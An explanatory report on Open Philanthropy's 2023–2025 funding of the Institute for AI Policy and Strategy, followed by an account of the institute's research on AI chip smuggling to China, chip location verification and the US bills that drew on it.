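# Open Philanthropy's funding of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, 2023–2025

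## How much did Open Philanthropy give IAPS, and on what terms?

In 2024 and 2025, Open Philanthropy recommended three grants totalling $15,350,025 to the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a US think tank that studies how governments can reduce the risks of advanced AI. Open Philanthropy, a US grantmaker funded mainly by Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, is the institute's largest known backer. Rethink Priorities, a research nonprofit, launched IAPS in autumn 2023. IAPS researchers work on AI standards and regulation, international agreements, and compute governance, which means using control over AI chips and data centres, or knowledge of them, to steer how people develop and use AI.

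"Recommended" is Open Philanthropy's term. Its staff choose the grantee and the amount, and in most cases Good Ventures, the couple's foundation, pays. Open Philanthropy has directed more than $4 billion since 2014, according to Ohio State's *Event Recap*, a notice for researchers seeking funding, so IAPS accounts for less than half a percent of its giving. All three grants were made before Open Philanthropy changed its name to Coefficient Giving in November 2025.

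### From research team to think tank

IAPS began as the AI Governance and Strategy team at Rethink Priorities, which has close ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited resources. In June 2023 the team, co-led by Michael Aird, had 11 staff. It had recently narrowed its work to four streams of one to three people each: compute governance, China, US regulation, and "lab governance", meaning safety measures that AI companies could adopt themselves. Most of these streams had started only that spring. The team thought that policymakers wanted more work than it could supply, and that it could hire more people if it found the money. It also planned to shift some effort from AI companies to governments, and to argue more for particular proposals, though it would still spend more effort on working out which proposals were good.

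IAPS adopted its new name that autumn. Rethink Priorities announced the launch in a short notice, *Introducing the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy*. IAPS's longer post of the same title lists three teams: AI regulation, compute governance, and international governance and China. Lab governance no longer had its own team, although the post still refers to "the above four areas", presumably a leftover from a draft. IAPS had staff in San Francisco, Washington, London and Oxford, and offered long research reports and quick briefings for officials.

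IAPS's *Governance* names Rethink Priorities as the institute's fiscal sponsor, the registered charity that receives its money, employs its staff and is legally responsible for it. IAPS is therefore not a separate charity. Rethink Priorities' operations department handles IAPS's administration, and IAPS is accountable to Rethink Priorities' board.

Peter Wildeford, who co-founded IAPS, was its Chief Advisory Executive until the institute changed its leadership in the second half of 2025, when he became Chief Strategy Officer. IAPS announced the changes in *The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy Appoints Jenny Marron*. Marron, the new Executive Director, had joined in October 2024 to run policy and engagement, after working at the White House National Security Council and the State Department. Zoe Williams, who had worked on lab governance on the previous team, became Managing Director.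 Amanda El-Dakhakhni took charge of compute policy, and Renan Araujo of talent programmes and events.

### The three grants

Open Philanthropy first put the January 2024 grant at $2,916,898, then changed the figure in July 2024. Good Ventures' *Institute for AI Policy and Strategy* (2024) gives the revised sum of $3,011,895, about $95,000 more, without a reason for the increase. A smaller grant followed in April 2024, for which Good Ventures' *Institute for AI Policy and Strategy — General Support (April 2024)* (2024) and Open Philanthropy give the same sum. A year later, Open Philanthropy made a grant three times the size of the other two together. Good Ventures' *Institute for AI Policy and Strategy — General Support (2025)* (2025) describes it simply as general support, which means money for the organisation's work as a whole rather than one project.

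| Date | Amount | Period | Stated purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2024 | $3,011,895 (first published as $2,916,898) | Not published | Staff salaries and other operating costs, including researcher development |
| April 2024 | $828,049 | Not published | Staff salaries and other operating costs, including researcher development |
| April 2025 | $11,510,081 | Two years | General support |
| **Total** | **$15,350,025** | | |

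The last grant works out at about $5.76 million a year. If the 2024 money covered the fifteen months until April 2025, IAPS had been receiving about $3.1 million a year from Open Philanthropy, and the new grant nearly doubled that. IAPS now brings in money on roughly the same scale as its sponsor, Rethink Priorities, which gave its own core budget for 2026 as $7.5 million, for work ranging from global health to animal welfare.

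Open Philanthropy's published terms don't list any reports IAPS had to produce, targets it had to meet, or conditions for receiving the second year's money, though the private grant agreements may well include some of these. According to the public record, IAPS could decide for itself how to divide the 2025 money between chips, regulation and its fellowship.

There seems to be no renewal so far, and none is due yet: two years from April 2025 runs to about April 2027.

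### Where the 2023 money came from

Open Philanthropy seems to have made no grant in IAPS's own name in 2023, the year the institute opened. *The new think tanks influencing AI policy in Washington* (Matsakis, 2023), an October article on the news site Semafor, reported that Rethink Priorities was paying for IAPS instead, and had received $2.7 million from Open Philanthropy in 2022 to study AI governance.

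The funder's records support this. Open Philanthropy recommended $2,728,319 over two years to Rethink Priorities to expand its AI governance research. A later notice dates that grant to March 2022, so the money was due to run out in March 2024, about two months after the first grant to IAPS by name. The January 2024 grant therefore looks more like a renewal under a new name than a bet on a new organisation.

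Open Philanthropy also recommended one small grant in 2023, of $154,801, to Rethink Priorities for AI governance research "with a focus on hardware security features". The funder's notice has no date, but Longterm Wiki's *Grant* (2026), an entry in a third-party database, dates it to April 2023. At about that time, Onni Aarne, one of the team's two compute researchers, was studying mechanisms built into AI chips that could restrict dangerous uses or let a developer prove what it had done with the chips. The grant very probably paid for that project, an early piece of the chip research for which IAPS later became known.

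The relationship dates back to July 2021, when Open Philanthropy gave Rethink Priorities a contract for research on AI governance. The contract was worth $612,185 after a revision in March 2022. Together with the two grants that followed, it brought Open Philanthropy's commitments to this line of work to about $3.5 million before IAPS received anything in its own name. If all of that money went to the team that became IAPS, the total from 2021 to 2025 is about $18.8 million.

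### What the funder has said about its reasons

Open Philanthropy's notices give almost no reasons for the three IAPS grants. Each notice describes IAPS in a sentence and places the grant within the funder's focus on "potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence". They don't explain why the sum rose steeply in 2025 or what the funder thought of the work it had already funded.

The 2021 contract is a partial exception. Open Philanthropy said then that the research might help inform its own strategy for AI policy grants, so it was partly buying analysis for its own use. According to the notice, Luke Muehlhauser was the grant investigator, the staff member responsible for assessing the case, and Rethink Priorities' staff reviewed the text before publication. Nothing comparable exists for the IAPS grants, so it's unclear whether Open Philanthropy still had this motive after it moved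 from a contract to general support.

The rest has to be inferred from general statements. Open Philanthropy's *Our AI governance grantmaking so far* defined AI governance broadly, as the norms, policies, laws, politics and institutions that will affect how AI turns out for society. The funder said it wanted to support both research and "practice and influence", which would improve the odds that good ideas take effect. IAPS does both. Coefficient Giving's *Request for Proposals*, with a deadline in January 2026, offered money for technical AI governance, policy, law, international coordination and strategic analysis, as well as training programmes and general support. IAPS fits nearly every item on that list, but so would many other organisations. The fit explains why IAPS was eligible, but not why it got $11.5 million.

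### How dependent is IAPS on one funder?

The only other large donor on the public record is Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, who gives through the Survival and Flourishing Fund. The fund asks a panel of evaluators to estimate how much good more money would do at each applicant, then combines their estimates with Tallinn's view of how far to trust each evaluator. The fund recommended $183,000 for IAPS in its *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2024) and $572,000 in its *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025). Both sums go through Rethink Priorities.

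Tallinn pledged $300,000 of the 2025 figure, more than half, to match dollar for dollar what IAPS raised from others by 30 June 2026. The other $272,000 did not have this condition. It is not public whether IAPS raised the full $300,000 from others.

In 2025, a specialised three-person panel, the Freedom Track, accounted for $538,000 of the $572,000, and the six-person main panel for only $34,000. The Survival and Flourishing Fund designed its process to favour projects that at least one evaluator is excited about, so the award shows that IAPS had one or two keen supporters among the evaluators but is very weak evidence of what the others thought. The fund planned to announce its 2026 recommendations in autumn 2026, which could slightly change this assessment.

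If these are all the grants, Open Philanthropy supplied about 97 percent of the money committed to IAPS in 2024 and 2025. If IAPS claimed the whole match, other donors must have given an additional $300,000, which lowers the share to about 94 percent. Both figures are probably too high, since they leave out gifts from individuals and from institutions that don't publish their grants. Around 90 percent seems a reasonable guess. A better estimate would need IAPS's full income, but IAPS files no tax return of its own because it is a project of Rethink Priorities.

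Such dependence is not unusual in this field. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a much larger Washington think tank on technology policy, received $97 million from Open Philanthropy between 2019 and 2021, nearly all of its funding at the time. IAPS is free to spend its current grant as it likes, but it would probably not survive in its present form if Open Philanthropy stopped funding it.

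### The rules on independence

IAPS has published two conflicting accounts of how it protects its independence. In the *Governance* text, IAPS says that it takes no money from for-profit organisations, or any that it believes might compromise its intellectual independence, and that its funds come "solely" from non-profit philanthropic organisations and individual donors. In the other, IAPS lists an "allied government" among its funders and emphasises its editorial control over its work.

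The two statements can't both have been true at the same time, because a government is neither a philanthropy nor an individual. The ban on corporate money also appears in the launch post, where IAPS said that it did "not accept funding from for-profit organizations". So the strict wording is probably older and the version with the government funder is probably current, though the *Governance* text has no date to confirm this. A government grant would lower Open Philanthropy's share of IAPS's income, but outsiders can't calculate by how much.

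The change makes it much harder for outsiders to check whether IAPS is keeping its promise. They could test the older promise about who pays, at least in principle, by looking for a corporate donor, but a funder who puts pressure on a researcher is unlikely to announce it, so a promise of editorial control is difficult to verify. However, the older rule set no limit on how much money could come from a single philanthropy.

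### What critics have said, and of whom

IAPS first drew critical press attention less than a month after it began publishing. Matsakis reported, citing one unnamed person, that it had been coordinating with the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), an established think tank that Open Philanthropy also funds. Neither organisation responded to her. The claim is easy to believe, because in June 2023 the team working on US regulation planned to spend three months advising contacts at think tanks, technical organisations and government bodies on their outreach. These contacts had the connections and standing to influence policy directly. However, think tanks with similar aims talk to each other all the time, so coordination alone isn't a serious criticism.

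Matsakis also argued, in a passage labelled as her own view, that IAPS and other new groups belonged to a single ideological tradition, and that lawmakers also needed to hear from people outside it. She described that tradition as concerned above all with AI overtaking humans as the dominant power on Earth.

Most criticism of Open Philanthropy's influence in Washington has been about grantees other than IAPS. Politico's October 2023 investigation, *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*, focused on the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a nonprofit that places technology fellows in congressional offices and federal agencies and pays their salaries. Open Philanthropy had set aside nearly $3 million for the first group of fellows. Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog, saw a conflict of interest in letting such fellows work on AI laws,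 given Open Philanthropy's ties to the AI companies OpenAI and Anthropic. Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley, feared that talk of existential danger would draw attention away from present harms such as bias and misinformation, and that a licensing system for advanced AI would entrench a few big companies.

Remco Zwetsloot, Horizon's director, replied that the fellowship pursued no particular policy goals and did not screen applicants for a belief in long-term AI risk. Mike Levine, a spokesperson for Open Philanthropy, said that many of its AI policy grantees did not share its worries about catastrophe, and that the rules in question would cost rich companies more than small ones. The RAND Corporation and CSET, two other grantees in the story, said that funders had no say over their findings.

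Stretton's complaint is about people who work inside government on an outside salary, so it doesn't apply to researchers who write reports at a think tank. Raji's complaint applies at least in part, because IAPS exists to work on the risks of advanced AI and Open Philanthropy funds it for that reason.

Later critics turned to export controls, the US rules that in this case restrict sales of advanced AI chips to China. In late 2025, the Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* cited one Horizon fellow who had supported export controls at the House Foreign Affairs Committee and another who had researched them at the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs them. Horizon replied that only the host offices direct the fellows' work. By then the chipmaker Nvidia, which stood to make as much as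 $50 billion a year from selling AI chips to China, was lobbying against new limits on chip sales by blaming them on "A.I. doomers".

The Washington Examiner returned to the subject in April 2026 with *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy*, which follows Benjamin Buchanan, who went from CSET to the Biden White House and helped design the chip restrictions. Senator Ted Cruz had complained in 2024 that AI fellows might be shaping policy to benefit their organisations' funders. Buchanan told the newspaper that he had followed every legal and ethics rule and answered only to the president and senior White House staff.

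Neither Examiner article mentions IAPS, but the second raises a question about Open Philanthropy's ties to Anthropic that is relevant to it. Moskovitz invested in Anthropic in 2021, and his stake was reportedly worth about $500 million by 2025, when he moved it to his charity to avoid the appearance of a conflict. Anthropic has urged the US government to keep its chip export controls, which IAPS studies with Moskovitz's money. Muehlhauser, the investigator on the 2021 contract, was also on Anthropic's board by 2023. A ban on corporate donations doesn't address this kind of link, because Good Ventures is a foundation regardless of what shares its founders own.

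Moskovitz told Politico in 2023 that any return on the investment would go back into his philanthropic work, and Levine said that Muehlhauser had no financial interest in the company. There is no public evidence that the funder, let alone Anthropic, has steered a finding at IAPS. A simpler explanation for their agreement, which the Washington Examiner itself offered, is that donors often back people who already think as they do. The team had chosen chips and China as subjects before IAPS existed, though by then Open Philanthropy had been funding the team for two years.

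## What has IAPS found out about AI chips and export controls?

IAPS's best-known finding is that smugglers probably took more than 100,000 advanced AI chips into China in 2024, in breach of US export controls. *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (Grunewald and Fist, 2025) gives a median estimate of about 140,000, but says the true number could be as low as 10,000 or as high as several hundred thousand. Erich Grunewald works on chips at IAPS, and Tim Fist is an adjunct fellow at CNAS, which published the paper.

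Governments care about AI chips because hardware is the easiest part of AI to control. Anyone can copy an algorithm across a border in seconds, but training a leading model takes thousands of specialised chips, and few companies can make good ones. Nvidia has an estimated 80 to 95 percent of the market. Grunewald and Fist looked at 22 notable models developed entirely in China by 2025 and found that only two were trained on Chinese chips.

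### What the rules forbid and allow

The US began restricting sales of AI chips to China in October 2022 and has changed the rules several times since. Nvidia sold slightly weaker chips designed to comply until the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) banned those too in October 2023. Nvidia's next chip for China was the much weaker H20. The Trump administration halted H20 exports in April 2025 and allowed them again three months later, according to Becher's *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*. It then agreed to license the H200, a far more powerful chip. Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026) reports that the chips passed through the United States so that the government could collect a 25 percent tariff.

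In July 2026 Jeffrey Kessler, a senior Commerce Department official, told Congress that only a "very small quantity" of H200s had reached China (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals*). The first deliveries to the Chinese companies ByteDance and Tencent came in August. The US had reportedly licensed up to 100,000 chips for each company, but most of them had to stay outside the mainland (James, 2026, *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*). In November, Betz (2026) reported in *Nvidia halts China AI chip shipments despite US approval* that Nvidia had sold $2.4 billion worth of licensed chips to China in a single quarter and then stopped shipping them. The H200 still has US approval, but Nvidia's most advanced chips remain off limits.

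BIS tightened the rules again on 19 November 2026. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a guide by the law firm Morrison Foerster, describes a new control on renting computing power. A company now needs a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if it knows the data centre will provide a large amount of computing to firms based in China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo. The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", the measure BIS uses to compare chips. Nvidia's H100 scores about 15,800, so the threshold equals roughly 760 H100s.

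The same rule requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk that buyers will pass them on. Buyers headquartered in the US are exempt. BIS also formally withdrew most of the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing scheme from the last days of the Biden administration. The Trump administration had declined to enforce it since May 2025.

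All of these controls target data-centre chips rather than gaming hardware, so IAPS has studied whether consumer graphics cards, bought in large numbers, could undermine the controls. It also works on data-centre security, since keeping chips out of China achieves much less if someone can steal the models trained on those chips.

### Estimating how many chips smugglers moved

Grunewald's first IAPS report on smuggling came out in 2023, when journalists had found only small deals of a few dozen chips. Fist and Grunewald built on it that October in *Preventing AI Chip Smuggling to China*, estimating a 50 percent chance that smugglers would move more than 12,500 chips in 2024 if they made a concerted effort. In a June 2025 paper at CNAS, their median estimate for 2024 was eleven times as high. Open Philanthropy supported both IAPS and the CNAS paper.

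Nobody could count the chips directly, because BIS has six export control officers for all of East, South and Southeast Asia, and Chinese law reportedly limits what BIS can investigate inside China. Chip companies have little reason to look closely, because exporters face criminal penalties only for wilful violations. Researchers could trace Western chips in Russian weapons only because Ukrainian soldiers had recovered the hardware.

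Grunewald and Fist relied on scattered evidence instead, starting with reports of large-scale smuggling from six news outlets. In one case, The Information found that a Chinese company had ordered about 2,400 H100s for $120 million through a broker in Malaysia. The broker helped it set up a Malaysian shell company with its own website, then rented space in a local data centre so that the chips would be there if Nvidia sent inspectors. The chips went to China some weeks later. Other sellers told reporters that they labelled their shipments as tea or toys.

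Grunewald and Fist also searched three Chinese online marketplaces for H100s and H200s and checked the results by hand. They found 132 listings: 57 for servers, which usually hold eight chips, and 75 for single cards. Among sellers who reported their stock, those selling servers averaged about 1,200 chips and those selling cards about 400. If every listing had that much stock, the total would be just under 100,000 chips. But some listings were probably fake, and big buyers would go straight to a supplier, so they treated the listings mainly as evidence that a market existed.

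Grunewald and Fist estimated the total with a Monte Carlo model, in which a computer repeatedly picks a value for each unknown quantity from a plausible range and calculates the result. The spread of results shows how uncertain the answer is, provided that the ranges are sensible. The model covers two routes. In the first, shell companies buy fairly small numbers of chips from resellers outside China. In the second, real cloud companies act as fronts, buy in bulk from server makers or chipmakers, and send part of each order to China.

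| Route | Unknown quantity | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Shell companies | Vendors selling into China | 38 to 150 |
| Shell companies | Chips sold per vendor per month | 17 to 1,000 |
| Front cloud companies | Companies involved | 1 to 10 |
| Front cloud companies | Chips each company buys per year | 10,000 to 100,000 |
| Front cloud companies | Share sent on to China | 40 to 99 percent |

They gave a 75 percent chance that smugglers were using only the first route on a large scale, a 20 percent chance that smugglers were using both, and a 5 percent chance that this whole account was wrong.

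Grunewald and Fist then compared their estimate with the other AI chips that China acquired in 2024, mainly H20s and Huawei's Ascend chips. They estimated that smuggled chips made up 10 percent of China's new computing power for training models, with a range of 1 to 40 percent around that median. For inference, which means running models after training, the median was 6 percent and the range 1 to 30 percent. The share is lower for inference partly because the H20, which China could buy legally, is relatively good at it. These percentages are more uncertain than the smuggling estimate alone because they also depend on an estimate of Huawei's output.

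### How far to trust the estimate

The total depends mostly on how many chips a typical vendor sells, because the top of that range is almost 60 times the bottom, while the number of vendors varies only fourfold. If 75 vendors each sold 130 chips a month, roughly the geometric midpoint of each range, the first route would deliver 117,000 chips a year. But Grunewald and Fist's own tally of news reports suggests that vendors sell an average of about 200 chips a year, or 17 a month. At that rate, 70 vendors would sell 14,000 chips a year, a tenth of the median estimate.

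They used 17 a month as the bottom of the range because journalists had found single deals of 2,000 to 4,800 chips, and because the most professional smugglers may never appear in the press. That choice seems reasonable to me in principle, but it means most of the estimated chips come from sales that nobody has documented.

Grunewald and Fist say they focused on how smuggling could succeed rather than how it could fail, which probably raises the figure.

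The model is therefore useful for showing that smuggling on this scale is plausible and that BIS should find out more, but it can't confirm that 140,000 chips crossed the border. In one passage Grunewald and Fist write that the evidence "strongly suggests" at least 100,000, but a range starting at 10,000 doesn't support that. Before publication, Grunewald had given The Economist a still higher estimate, between a tenth and a half of China's training capacity, according to AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (2025).

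Later evidence makes the low end of the range look less likely. In 2025, Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* reported that a Financial Times investigation had found that $1 billion worth of Nvidia chips reached China in three months. At that rate, the total for a year would be $4 billion, which is consistent with Grunewald and Fist's estimate that 100,000 smuggled chips would be worth "several billion dollars."

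In March 2026, US prosecutors charged three men with smuggling AI chips into China, according to a letter published by the Senate Banking Committee. The letter also quotes Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, as saying in May 2025 that there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion". Another letter, from Senator Cotton's office, describes smugglers who used hair dryers to remove labels from real servers, then stuck the labels on dummy servers to fool auditors. Wccftech put the value of the chips at $2.5 billion in what appears to be the same case. At $50,000 a chip, the price in the Malaysian order, that would be about 50,000 chips, though not necessarily in one year. These are allegations, and court cases reveal only the schemes that investigators catch, so they can't establish the total number of smuggled chips either.

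### How location verification works

The dummy servers show why visits by inspectors are not enough. Onni Aarne and colleagues at IAPS have worked on location verification, an automated alternative. It is a "hardware-enabled mechanism", like the on-chip controls Aarne was studying in 2023.

The method relies on timing. Modern Nvidia data-centre chips hold a secret cryptographic key that they can use to prove their identity. A trusted "landmark" server at a known location sends the chip a new random number, signed to show that the request is genuine. The chip signs the number with its own key and returns it. The number is different each time, so nobody can prepare the reply in advance, and no machine can produce it without the key. The server times the exchange. Since signals can't travel faster than light, the delay limits how far away the chip can be.

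Light in optical fibre travels about 200 km per millisecond. If a chip's reply reaches a server 10 milliseconds after the server sent its challenge, the signal took at most 5 milliseconds each way, so the chip is within 1,000 km of the server. Kuala Lumpur is about 2,000 km from mainland China, so a chip that replies that fast to a server there can't be on the mainland. The chip is probably much closer than 1,000 km, because cables rarely run straight and network equipment adds delay. A cautious regulator might allow for radio links, which carry signals at about 300 km per millisecond, but that would only raise the limit to 1,500 km, still well short of China.

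Verifying a chip's location is harder near China's border. Hanoi is about 150 km from China, so a server there would need to receive a reply within about 1.5 milliseconds, which leaves very little time for ordinary network delays.

A fast reply proves that a chip is nearby, but a slow one could be caused by distance, congestion or a delay the owner added deliberately. AI Frontiers points out that if the delay left an implausibly wide range of possible locations, that would itself be a warning sign. To fake a fast reply for a chip in China, a smuggler would have to extract the key stored on it, which takes highly specialised tools.

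Disconnecting the chip would be much easier. The seller would know it had gone missing, but not where it was, and the chip would keep working. BIS would still need staff to investigate. The check also doesn't show who is using a chip, so a Chinese company that rents computing power in Malaysia would pass. The November 2026 rule on remote access is meant to close that gap.

### The dispute over feasibility

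IAPS researchers estimated that the necessary firmware update could cost Nvidia less than $1 million and take as little as six months, Transformer reported. They also expected the system to need 100 to 500 landmark servers at about $25,000 a year each, or $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year in total, a small fraction of the value of the Malaysian order.

The Semiconductor Industry Association, a trade group that includes Nvidia, is much less optimistic. In March 2026 it opposed the Chip Security Act, which would require location checks, and called the bill's tracking mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible", according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). In July 2025, industry groups had already asked for a full review of technical feasibility.

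Developers have demonstrated the timing method on H100s, so "untested" is too strong. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which campaigns for the bill, also complains that the trade groups want proof that the system works worldwide before anyone deploys it, when only deployment could provide that proof. Reuters reported in May 2025 that Google already tracks the chips in its own data centres, but this is weak evidence because Google has no reason to deceive its own tracking system. The industry has a fair point that a method can work for cooperative owners and still fail against smugglers.

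Nvidia also objects on grounds of security and trust. When Chinese authorities questioned the safety of its chips, the company replied that they had no kill switches or backdoors and argued that both were bad ideas. Critics have compared location checks to the Clipper Chip, a US government proposal of the 1990s that would have given officials access to encrypted communications. Supporters reply that a timing check needs neither a kill switch nor access to the customer's data, and reveals only roughly where the chip is. This answers the main fear about the design, but any new firmware could contain flaws, and foreign customers may still prefer chips whose location the US government can't check.

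They may also worry about a stricter law that Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman and former physicist who co-sponsored the bill, plans to propose in 2027. It would require advanced chips to have a licence to operate, which would be much closer to a kill switch.

Foster has also questioned the claim that tracking may be infeasible. He told MIT Technology Review, in an article published on 12 November 2026, that Nvidia's representatives had privately accepted that the company could meet the bill's requirements. Bot Mutiny's *Rep. Foster Says Nvidia Privately Told Him It Could Implement Chip Tracking* (2026) quotes him describing their reaction as "yeah, of course we can do this." Foster said they never put it in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to the magazine's request for comment.

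Nvidia's own actions are better evidence. On 30 November 2026, Nvidia announced that it would require non-US "neoclouds" (newer companies that rent out AI chips) to use Fleet Intelligence, a tool that lets customers verify the identity and location of their chips for BIS audits. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) reports that the tool uses communication delays and other data from the servers, which would make it similar to the method that IAPS studied. The tool covers just over 100,000 chips so far, fewer than Grunewald and Fist's median estimate of the number of chips smuggled in a single year.

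## What has IAPS proposed to the US government, and what was taken up?

A weaker version of one of IAPS's main proposals, checking where exported AI chips are, is close to becoming US law. In early December 2026, congressional leaders agreed to include the Chip Security Act in the annual defence bill. A second bill, which would reward people who report export violations, has passed the Senate but not the House. IAPS says that both bills drew on its research. The timing is consistent with this, but other organisations wanted the same measures, and most of the public evidence for IAPS's influence comes from IAPS itself.

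IAPS's *Response to OSTP RFI on AI Action Plan* (2025) sets out much of what IAPS wanted in 2025. IAPS sent it to the White House science office on 14 March, when the administration was collecting ideas for a national AI plan. The submission came before both bills, so it is useful for judging how much credit IAPS deserves for them. Grunewald and Fist's smuggling estimate came out in June 2025, after both bills, so any influence on the original bills must have come from earlier work.

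The $11.5 million grant also came too late to explain the bills. Open Philanthropy made it in April 2025, the same month senators introduced the reward bill, and the Chip Security Act followed in May. If Open Philanthropy's money helped shape the bills as introduced, that money almost certainly came from the smaller grants made in 2024 or earlier.

### Location verification and the Chip Security Act

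IAPS's best claim to influence is its work on location verification for chips. Asher Brass and Onni Aarne published an IAPS report on the subject in April 2024, thirteen months before the Chip Security Act reached the House. Aarne later described their paper as "the first full report on the idea". He had also co-written a CNAS paper on chip security features in January 2024, so IAPS was not the only organization working on the subject.

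The March 2025 submission was more cautious than the bill. IAPS asked the government to commission a feasibility study of location checks based on signal delay, and to try out a central registry of chips at BIS. The bill's sponsors skipped the study, and their original version gave the Commerce Department 180 days to require location verification for advanced chips sent abroad.

A revised draft of the U.S. House's *Chip Security Act* (2025), dated 15 July, extended the department's deadline to a year and listed several kinds of check that would count. One was "ping-based location verification through a trusted, landmark server", the method IAPS had studied. This is the closest match between the bill and IAPS's research, but it's only modest evidence of influence. The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that supported the bill, described the same method three days later in its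 own *The Chip Security Act* (2025).

The draft would also allow on-site inspections, or certificates from US companies that keep control of their chips. It would permit but not require the Commerce Department to keep a record of each chip's location and user, much like the registry IAPS wanted.

By March 2026, the main requirement of the Chip Security Act no longer mentioned location verification by name. The new wording, quoted in Rehman's *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (2026), calls for a mechanism "that enables reliable verification" of whether someone has illegally diverted a chip. The Commerce Department would choose the mechanism, and periodic inspections could be enough. Rehman, a blogger who disclaims any legal expertise, objects that smugglers could prepare for inspections they saw coming. The worry is reasonable, since smugglers have allegedly fooled auditors with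 dummy servers. Rehman also calculates that stronger checks might not become compulsory until about four years after the bill passes.

Reports conflict on how the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved this version on 26 March 2026. Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026) reported a voice vote, which leaves no count. But the bill tracker wtfvote.us, in *Chip Security Act*, reproduces a congressional action that lists a recorded vote of 42 to 0, and Rep. Bill Huizenga's office gave the same result in *UNANIMOUS*. The evidence for the recorded vote is stronger, and Bloomberg Government may have published before the committee held it.

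Huizenga, the bill's Republican sponsor, said that day that it supported the administration's AI Action Plan and had benefited from the administration's technical help and from industry feedback. John Moolenaar, who chairs the House's select committee on China, also linked it to the Plan. Neither mentioned a think tank in the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security Act* (2026). Their silence is only weak evidence against IAPS's influence, since Republicans have an obvious reason to credit a Republican president. But the Plan can't have inspired the original bill, which predates it by two months.

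### What reached the AI Action Plan

The White House published the AI Action Plan in July 2025. In a review of its year, IAPS (2025) said that the Plan's provisions on location verification and research priorities reflected its recommendations.

The claim about location verification is plausible. In IAPS's reaction to the Plan, Aarne noted that the White House had only called for "exploration" of the idea, which is close to the feasibility study IAPS had requested. But the Chip Security Act had been before Congress for two months by then, so officials could have got the idea from the bill.

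IAPS had asked the White House to list critical AI security technologies in its next national research plan. The Action Plan promised that the research plan would include work on interpretability (understanding how AI models produce their answers), control and robustness. The Action Plan also proposed a programme at DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. IAPS had suggested similar research, but in new centres at the Energy Department's laboratories. Joe O'Brien, an IAPS researcher, still wanted the government to add work on how AI agents interact, one of the five priority areas in IAPS's submission.

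Two other parts of the Plan match IAPS's requests at least as well, though IAPS did not list them among its successes in the annual review. They call for intelligence agencies to help BIS find smugglers and for the government to monitor foreign AI projects that could affect national security. Such overlaps are easy to find because IAPS made dozens of recommendations, many of which any security-minded adviser might have proposed.

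### Paying people who report violations

Senators Mike Rounds, a Republican, and Mark Warner, a Democrat, introduced the Stop Stealing Our Chips Act on 10 April 2025 (Sen. Mark Warner's office, *Warner, Rounds Introduce Legislation to Prevent Smuggling of American AI Chips*, 2025). The bill copies a programme at the US financial regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), that has paid informants more than $2.2 billion since 2010.

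Under the export version described in IAPS's *Issue Brief*, someone with original information could report a violation to BIS anonymously, and the law would protect them from employer retaliation. BIS would have 60 days to decide whether the report was credible and would have to investigate if it was. If the case led to penalties above $1 million, the informant could receive 10 to 30 percent of the fine. The penalties would also pay for running the programme, so Congress would not need to provide new funding.

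The rewards could be very large, because BIS can fine a company up to twice the value of a transaction. For the $120 million chip order that went to China through Malaysia, the maximum fine would be $240 million, and the informant would receive $24 million to $72 million of it.

But the informant gets nothing unless BIS can collect a penalty. Grunewald (2025), in *A Whistleblower Incentive Program to Enforce U.S. Export Controls*, called this the most notable concern and the hardest to predict. Many smugglers use small foreign resellers with no US presence, which BIS may need a foreign government's help to penalise. In the Malaysian case, the buyer was a shell company that might have had nothing to seize. Grunewald argued that informants could still report other companies in the chip trade, many of which are large and have US assets.

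Another risk is that BIS would pursue unfair fines if it could spend the proceeds freely, so IAPS recommended limiting the money to rewards and the programme's core costs. It also pointed to Singapore, where police arrested three people in early 2025 over $390 million of servers after an anonymous tip. The case shows that insiders will come forward, although this one apparently did so without the new reward.

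IAPS's claim to have shaped this bill is weaker than its claim about location verification. It said in its annual review that the bill incorporated its research on a whistleblower programme. Its March 2025 submission asked for such a programme, funded by penalties, but in only one sentence, and IAPS sent it just 27 days before the senators introduced the bill. Senate staff were probably already drafting by then, and they could copy the SEC's programme. IAPS may have spoken to them earlier in private, but there is no public record of it.

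Grunewald's article came out in June, two months after the bill, as did the smuggling paper, which Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Needs New AI Chip Notification Requirement, Whistleblower Program, Researchers Say* (2025) appears to describe. They could have helped the bill advance, but they came out too late to have inspired it. IAPS acknowledges in the issue brief that CNAS, the think tank American Compass and the US-China Commission, which advises Congress, also recommended such a programme.

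The idea has had little opposition in Congress. In July 2025, Senate appropriators urged BIS to set up rewards for whistleblowers, according to Export Compliance Daily's *Senate Panel Backs BIS Whistleblower Program, Eyes BIS Budget Increase* (2025). The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a companion bill 43–1 on 22 April 2026, according to the bill tracker FastDemocracy. The full Senate passed its version on 20 May without objection.

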